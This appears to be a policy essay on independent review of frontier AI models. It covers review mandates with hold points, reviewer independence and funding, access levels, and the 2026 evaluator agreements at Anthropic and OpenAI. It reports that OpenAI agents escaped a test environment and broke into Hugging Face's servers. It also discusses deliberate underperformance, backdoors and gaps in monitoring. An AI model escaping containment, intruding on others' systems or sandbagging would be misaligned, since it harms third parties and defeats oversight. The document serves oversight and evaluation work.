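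Liability is a more practical difficulty. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a model, a large developer could lose more in a few weeks than a nonprofit reviewer could ever repay. If the reviewer wrongly approves a model that harms people, the victims may sue both the reviewer and the developer. A contract between the two can limit their claims against each other, but not the victims' claims.

One option is for the reviewer to make findings and a public authority to act on them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has described a version in which the Commerce Department uses an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz quotes the proposal and criticises the bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In the exchange with Amodei that Mowshowitz covers, Nathan Calvin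 complained that the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block anything. Courts also take time, so this option works only if the model stays on hold until the judge decides.

A veto also gives a developer more reason to flatter or fund the reviewer, or to hire its staff, than it would have if the reviewer could only write reports, because the company needs permission to sell its main product. The usual protections are to keep the developer from choosing its own reviewer and to make the reviewer publish its reasons, but these only reduce the danger. A reviewer without powers can also come under a company's influence, and then its mild reports may reassure the public more than they should.

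The hardest objection to answer is that external review could weaken the developer's own sense of responsibility. Once an outsider has to approve a release, the company's staff may aim for approval rather than safety, and executives can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. To counter this, the mandate can define a favourable finding as the absence of an objection and leave the company fully liable. The effect on staff is harder to prevent, because people who expect a second check tend to be less careful with the first.

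On balance, a private reviewer should be able to delay a release for a limited time, but only a public authority should be able to forbid one. A nonprofit chosen by the developer lacks the public standing to impose a ban and the money to cover the losses if the ban is wrong. The arguments against a delay of two or three weeks are much weaker.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei supported his September pledge on embedded evaluators by citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Clubic reports that Anthropic later expanded on the comparison, saying that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to spot dangerous bets in time. Anthropic admitted that the parallel was imperfect.

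The comparison with bank examiners works best as an argument for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see much of this material and give the public their conclusions, and bank examiners solve a similar problem.

A bank cannot refuse an examination or end one early. In the United States, federal law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, and in serious cases remove its executives.

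An invited reviewer has none of these powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR cannot compel anyone to answer, and it acknowledged after its 2025 sabotage review that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also criticized the size of METR's team, which has six people inside Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), contrasting them with the teams of resident examiners and rotating staff at large banks.

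METR has one advantage over American bank examiners: it can tell the public what it found. Their reports are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Examiners also don't normally approve each new product before a bank sells it. They watch the bank and step in when its practices look unsafe. An AI reviewer with all the powers of a bank examiner would therefore have no automatic say over a launch. Its mandate would still need a hold point, a step the developer may not pass until a stated condition is met.

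### A specimen mandate for a model due in 30 days

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public on Wednesday 5 May 2027. The model resembles an earlier one that had a full review, and the reviewer has agreed to judge whether the evidence supports releasing this one to the public with the planned safeguards. The agreement sets five dates.

| Date | Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
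| Monday 5 April | Notice | The developer names the version, the users, the safeguards and every change since the last full review, and opens access to the model |
| Thursday 8 April | Evidence | The developer delivers the items on an agreed list, including failed tests and written objections from its own staff |
| Wednesday 28 April | Findings | The reviewer states in writing whether the evidence supports the release |
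| Monday 3 May | Reply | The chief executive accepts or rejects each finding, with reasons |
| Wednesday 5 May | Hold ends | The developer may release the model, unless the reviewer has found the evidence inadequate |

The reviewer gets 14 working days with the complete evidence, six fewer than the EU Code's benchmark. That may be enough for a model similar to one the reviewer already knows. For a large jump in capability, the developer would have to start the review at least eight calendar days earlier to meet the benchmark.

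An adverse finding extends the hold by 21 days, to 26 May, unless the developer fixes the problem sooner. After that, only the board can approve the release, and it must publish its reasons the same day. If the developer retrains the model or weakens a safeguard after 8 April, it must tell the reviewer, who decides within two working days whether the earlier evidence still applies.

If the reviewer has had everything since 8 April and still cannot finish by 28 April, it may extend all the remaining dates once, by a week. To do so, it must name the unfinished test and state which result would change its finding. If it misses the new date, the developer may release the model on 12 May but must announce that the review is incomplete. This keeps a reviewer from blocking a release indefinitely by asking for more tests.

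Now suppose the evidence arrives on Thursday 22 April, two weeks late. If the launch date were fixed and release were the default, the reviewer would have four working days before its findings were due, the same number SecureBio had with Astra. Under the specimen, the later deadlines run from the delivery of complete evidence, so the reviewer keeps its 20 calendar days. Its findings are due on 12 May, the reply is due on 17 May, and the hold ends on 19 May. The developer loses two weeks of sales because it delivered the evidence two weeks late.

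The parties may well disagree about whether the evidence was complete. The agreed list limits such disputes, and the reviewer has two working days after delivery to name anything missing. If it names nothing, the deadline is counted from the day of delivery. If the only missing item is a test of the filters that protect against misuse by the public, the developer could ask to release the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 May and delay general release until 19 May. The reviewer should agree only if the evidence it already has covers those customers and the tools they will use.

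A developer could still break the agreement and launch on 5 May. The reviewer could sue, but a court might not act before the model had reached millions of users. The mandate should therefore let the reviewer announce a breach immediately, without the developer's approval. Both sides should also publish the dates of the hold when the review begins, so that outsiders can notice a breach.

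## Choosing reviewers and keeping them independent

A reviewer with the power to delay a launch is unlikely to use it if it would lose too much by doing so. The developer may pay the reviewer's fees, buy other services from the same firm, hire the reviewer's staff, or decide who gets to test the next model. The reviewer's donors may own shares in the developer. Each of these ties gives the reviewer something to lose by reporting bad news. A tie doesn't show that a finding is wrong, but readers usually can't tell whether it affected the report.

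### What evaluators ask of each other

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that study and test AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce among its founding members. In 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 answer a checklist about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio revealed its four days with Astra in one of these disclosures. Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organisational or financial control of the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose lesser ties, such as a shareholding, but may keep them.

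More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They want every frontier company to embed outside evaluators, on at least five conditions:

- No frontier company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on what it finds.
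- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its own staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding if they reach them.
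- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work inside the company.

The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and concede that the field still needs far more work.

On 28 November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's twelve members are too closely tied to the AI industry to call themselves independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, says that people involved in the project then contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He reports no other response from the Forum's side, and this one did not persuade him. He found that the 19-page standard lacked safeguards that medical and scientific journals treat as routine.

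### Fees and other business

A reviewer that depends on one developer's fees loses its income if it loses that client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license AI evaluators. Without government oversight, he expects evaluators to depend on the large companies for revenue and to "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour.

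The letter's ban on pay that depends on findings would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring somebody else next year. A long contract protects reviewers more. If a developer pays a team $3 million a year and can cancel at a month's notice, one unwelcome finding in January could cost the team most of its income for the year. If the developer has paid for two years in advance, the same finding costs the team nothing until the contract comes up for renewal, though the team will still be thinking about renewal towards the end of the second year.

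Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation and also has other business with it. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI company, supplies the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pays for their work directly, citing its importance and urgency. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The 2025 partnership promotes other companies' use of Anthropic's tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluators addressed the potential conflict of interest.

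Accenture therefore fails the letter's first condition, unless a joint business group doesn't count as significant. The evaluation fee probably matters less to Accenture than it would to a small nonprofit, because Accenture has many other clients. But it has more to lose if its wider partnership with Anthropic goes wrong.

A firm in this position can separate its evaluators from its sales staff by giving them different managers and not tying evaluators' bonuses to the client's other spending. This keeps salespeople from pressuring evaluators, but the top executives still see both accounts. Accountants learned this from Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen slightly more for consulting and other services in 2000 than for auditing its books. Faculty may still do honest work. The letter's ban is the stronger safeguard, though it excludes some of the firms with the most staff, and a firm that has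 no other business with the client today may still hope to win some.

### Access in place of fees

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Donations fund most of its work, and it refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text in which developers measure and bill model use. METR disclosed in one report that the free tokens and its work on nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

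A donor could replace the free tokens by paying the list price, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the use of future access to influence present evaluations. He is largely right, because an evaluator that discloses what it received still has no way to document what it will lose next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Forum's letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

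The letter's protection against retaliation covers lawsuits and funding. A company could honour that protection and still invite a different evaluator to test its next model, without giving a reason. An agreement covering, say, the next four models would prevent the company from switching during that period. Embedding several organisations also helps, because dropping one critic leaves the others in place, although the company could still give the best access to the least critical. Kokotajlo thinks the balance of power between companies and evaluators will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

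Fear of retaliation can also silence the people whom evaluators need to interview. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The letter's section on retaliation covers evaluators but not the company's own staff.

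Accenture and METR depend on Anthropic in different ways. Accenture could lose sales, while METR could lose access to the models and records it studies. METR has disclosed its incentive, published a conflict-of-interest policy, and disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning in its review of the August risk report. On this evidence, METR is the more credible reviewer. But it may also be more dependent, because Accenture could operate without Anthropic, whereas METR cannot assess a company that denies it access.

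Outsiders have trouble checking whether a reviewer is independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects, had to infer independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. Publishing a reviewer's contract, with prices removed if necessary, would at least show how easily the developer could end it.

### Staff who move between developer and reviewer

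AEF-1 requires evaluators to state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. The answer can truthfully be no even if a staff member left the developer last week or has a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, where the checklist answer was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR had disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the AEF-1 question did not cover them.

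In another of his examples, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the employee's recent job at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Adding a similar period to AEF-1, along with questions about consulting and job offers, would take a few lines.

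Recusal is a stronger remedy than disclosure. It makes sense for anyone negotiating a job with the company under review, because that person could gain personally within weeks by pleasing the company. A ban on everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years would do more harm, because people who have trained a frontier model know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and nearly all of them learned it at a frontier company. Neither rule covers an evaluator who has no offer but hopes for one. A reviewing organization could reduce the temptation to please a potential employer by using contracts that bar its staff from joining a company within a year of evaluating it, though this would make recruitment harder.

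Bak-Coleman also found gaps concerning relatives and competitors. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then evaluates that company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal the gift. The rule against control covers only the company under evaluation, so it would allow a competitor to control the evaluator. In the closest real case he found, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a sensible rule for such cases, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

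### Donors with stakes in AI

Donations make an evaluator dependent on its donors instead. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put large sums into AI safety. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator with the same links to BP and Shell. He also applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

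This is a fair challenge to the word "independent", and some readers would say the Forum's members fail METR's test. But Bak-Coleman does not point to a finding that a donor changed, and he says his argument is about the structure and public trust, not anyone's intentions. It is also unclear which way donors would push. Someone who donates because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results, whatever their investments.

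METR's ban on donations from frontier company employees addresses the most direct conflict of interest. As worded on its website, the ban does not mention investors or former employees who kept their shares. The website's list of supporters gives neither amounts nor holdings. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 also lets donors leave their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Evaluators could publish every large donor's relevant holdings and cap each one's share of the budget, perhaps at 10%. A cap would not help much if ten donors all followed the same adviser. Public money diversifies an evaluator's funding, and METR receives some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

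### Too few reviewers

Strict rules on conflicts of interest leave few eligible reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialised private evaluators and government agencies. A developer can more easily justify hiring a reviewer with conflicts when few others are available.

Outside evaluators are raising money quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in total contributions METR received in 2024. The comparison overstates the growth of METR's annual budget if donors pay over several years. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, announced $40 million in new funding the same month and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30.

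METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so embedding six at Anthropic takes up more than a tenth of its staff. Jacob Krell, who doubted that six people could audit such a company, also told Global Security Mag that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests, and to leave something important unread. He wants Anthropic to add embedded reviewers as its models become more capable.

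By a rough estimate, keeping up with Anthropic's releases would take a team the size of Apollo's, about twenty people. Covering five such developers would therefore take 100 reviewers, more than twice METR's full-time staff. At $400,000 a year each, they would cost $40 million a year, so $71 million would pay them for about 21 months. The field could probably raise another $71 million sooner than it could find 100 qualified people with no ties to the companies.

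Some tests are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing responsibly with serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities would require buying information about them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. A frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. An evaluator that cannot pay for the safer test must either skip it or use the method the developer suggests.

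### Who chooses and who pays

Outside evaluations usually happen because a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the company controls the terms in both cases. Someone other than the company could choose the reviewers, pay them, or do both.

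| Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Main advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Work can start at once | The developer drops a critic |
| The board of a pooled industry fund | All developers, by a fixed formula | A bad report does not change what anyone pays | Developers dominate the board or cut their contributions together |
| A regulator | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The reviewer does not need the developer's goodwill | Political pressure and slow hiring |
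| The developer, from a state register | Usually the developer | Unqualified reviewers are excluded | The developer picks the mildest name on the list |

Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". In a pooled fund, each developer might pay according to its share of the industry's spending on computing. A company with 30% of that spending would owe $12 million towards a $40 million fund, whether the last report on its models was favorable or critical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends building trusted institutions before the first disaster and takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. German steam boiler owners founded and paid for TÜV's forerunners. A fund set up by AI developers would need a board they could not appoint or dismiss and a long commitment from each company.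 Otherwise, the developers could cut off its money as soon as its reviewers became inconvenient.

Unlike a fund, a regulator can require a company to admit the reviewer, and it need not carry out the reviews itself. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes that a public taskforce in the European Union vet and approve outside evaluators and periodically review their fitness. It follows an earlier proposal based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. However, a government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead may favour lenient reviewers, and Kalkar and colleagues warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry.

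A state register, such as the one California's AI auditors must join by 2029, can exclude people without the necessary skills, and the state can remove those who break the rules. But a register alone doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying their own reviewers. American companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, even though those auditors must register with the oversight board. A register would do more for independence if the state or a random draw assigned the reviewer.

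The best arrangement is probably for a pooled fund to pay reviewers and for a regulator to approve them, assign them and guarantee their access. Until a law provides for that, a developer could pay two years' fees in advance to a fund it doesn't control and let the fund choose from reviewers who meet the Forum's conditions. Anthropic could do this now, but under those conditions the fund could not choose Accenture while the two companies have a joint business group.

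## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

A reviewer still needs the developer's evidence even if the developer neither chose nor pays it. Before work starts, the two have to agree what the reviewer may see, what it must keep secret and what it may publish. These terms are hard to settle separately because a developer will show more to a reviewer it trusts with secrets, but a reviewer that promises to keep everything secret can't tell the public what it found.

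### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

The released version of a model is often the least informative one to test, because it refuses dangerous requests. If it won't explain how to grow a virus, the reviewer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, helps the reviewer find out. The reviewer can then put the same requests to the released version with its filters on and off, to see how much protection comes from the refusal training and how much from the filters. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help to show when a behaviour appeared.

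Charnock and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, which is further training on data the reviewer picks. It can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a better estimate of the most a determined attacker could get from the model.

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see only a summary. The full reasoning helps a reviewer tell a real failure from a refusal or deliberate underperformance. It is good evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so the reviewer should also ask whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning.

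Some kinds of access make testing more precise. Log-probabilities are numbers that let a tester calculate how likely a model was to give a particular answer. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the tester can get the 0.1% figure directly, at least for answers this short.

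Information about training data helps a reviewer predict what a model may have learned. A developer might disclose which topics it excluded, or estimate how much material with both peaceful and harmful uses got past its filters. The developer's own test results let the reviewer check its findings against the company's. The simplest way to do this is for the developer to give a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full transcripts are much more useful, because they can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly built test.

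Monitoring records show what models did while employees were using them, which an outsider's test cannot reproduce. The reviewer needs both the cases the monitor flagged and a sample of the activity it passed as harmless, because anything it missed will be in the activity it passed. Internal policies, such as the rules on which employees may use an unreleased model, show whether the company could operate its written safeguards in practice.

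Finally, the reviewer needs to talk to staff, because it can only request documents it knows exist. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio).

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort most of these items into three levels.

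- At Level 1, the reviewer can question the model and read its answers and reasoning. It can use checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and switch the filters on and off. It also gets basic information, such as the standing instructions the developer gives the model, and at least 20 business days. This suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses to each request, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
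- Level 3 adds full access to the model's internal calculations, complete test reports and a breakdown of the training data, for more than 20 business days. It suits cases in which the decision to deploy depends on the results.

The authors match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. In January 2026 they considered Level 2 clearly feasible for developers, and found that no outside evaluator had yet tried Level 3 methods on a closed model. Even Level 1 requires more time than many evaluators have had.

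More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who has all the training data. A reviewer who has only a week can do little with a thousand extra documents.

Read literally, the description of Level 3 would call for the deepest access in every review under a mandate with a hold point, because a hold point makes deployment depend on the review. That would include a review of a cheaper version of a familiar model. It makes more sense to set the level by how much more dangerous the model might be than the last one that had a full review.

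### What could leak

Developers have security reasons for caution, as well as the risk of embarrassment. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security risks of eight kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, and as medium if it helps substantially but isn't the main route.

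| What the reviewer can do | High risks | Medium risks |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Getting round safeguards | Copying the model through mass questioning, harmful use, stolen logins, access that outlasts the review |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Rebuilding a similar model, getting round safeguards, harmful use, stolen logins |
| Change the model | Tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the review | Theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen logins |
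| See settings and standing instructions | None | Getting round safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, access that outlasts the review |
| See training data | Rebuilding a similar model, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen logins |
| See test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding a similar model, getting round safeguards, stolen logins |
| Use connected tools and software | Access that outlasts the review | Getting round safeguards |
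| Reach the computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the review | Theft of the model, tampering, harmful use, accidental exposure |

The ratings are indicative, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A review doesn't require the developer to give out copies of its model. Reviewers can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which files they opened. Most of the table therefore supports supervising access much more than refusing it.

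The table has no row for conversations with staff. A reviewer who hands back a laptop after a visit will still remember how the company trains its models, and may later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues mention this risk, which became a central issue when developers began to negotiate with embedded evaluators.

### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a place inside the company, with access like an employee's. The same day, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

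In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

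If that ban covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them would lose an evaluator that already knows its systems. A ban that covered only individuals would protect secrets nearly as well, provided colleagues on different teams did not share what they learned.

By 8 October Anthropic's position had softened, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

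The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic conceded part of the point in its reply. A new evaluator may well misunderstand how a company's systems work, so there is good reason to let the company comment on a draft, and a comment is enough to correct a mistake. An approval right also lets the company block a correct finding, and for new evaluators it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

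### Two investigations at OpenAI

That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The researchers planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

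OpenAI redacted non-public information from the evaluators' report. The evaluators also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Contract terms that limit a company's cuts can't prevent reviewers from softening their own wording in the hope of being invited back.

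METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. As CNA reports, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The review found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

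OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Withholding the details of security flaws is reasonable because attackers could exploit them. It is harder to defend the terms that let OpenAI remove sensitive information from the summary and barred the evaluators from independently disclosing that it had done so. The evaluators expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The dismissal of three researchers

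Around the start of October, while the negotiations were under way, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post of 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

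Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

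OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement at length. OpenAI had earlier accused the researchers of passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The reports do not identify the material or the organisation.

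Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company can dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to describe what they leaked. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who saw a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR, for reasons nobody explained, will probably tell the next evaluator less.

An access agreement could reduce this danger by naming the staff who may speak to the reviewer, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use. The developer would promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms, which would protect an employee in Korbak's position who had done so. The company could cite the written terms if an employee broke them.

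### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, a day after METR called on developers to allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do, and it is setting up three tiers.

Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and are the only ones who need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can challenge redactions in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's.

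METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Reuters reports that six of its researchers have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

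The two accounts differ on customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters says METR has no access to these, whereas UA.News lists them as the categories Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference matters because a reviewer can judge whether leaving something out would mislead readers only if it has seen the material. If Reuters is right, METR's access is broad but falls short of Level 3 as Hurel and colleagues describe it, which includes the model's architecture.

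METR had published unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic before it had these terms. For example, METR (2026) found in an updated review of the February risk report that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The harder test came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and the company heavily redacted the assessment. Narrow redaction categories can evidently still cover a lot of text when the subject of the report is a trade secret.

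### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The resources are chosen to suit each assessment.

Apollo will publish two reports on its work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

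Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, which comes close to the Level 3 methods that no outsider had tried on a closed model as of January. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally states that the information is true (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had skipped a planned test, Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the test records or if OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions.

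The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to take back. However, employees are most useful to a reviewer when they know something that no document records, and in those cases the reviewer depends on the company's confirmation. A time limit would help, because OpenAI could not then hold up a finding by leaving the request for confirmation unanswered.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which may differ from those of the other three assessors.

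| Term | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Covert behaviour by selected models, over four months |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Staff on an approved list. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
| Internal messages | Not itemised, but access to internal systems is close to that of the risk teams | No access to Slack, the internal messaging tool, according to Von Arx |
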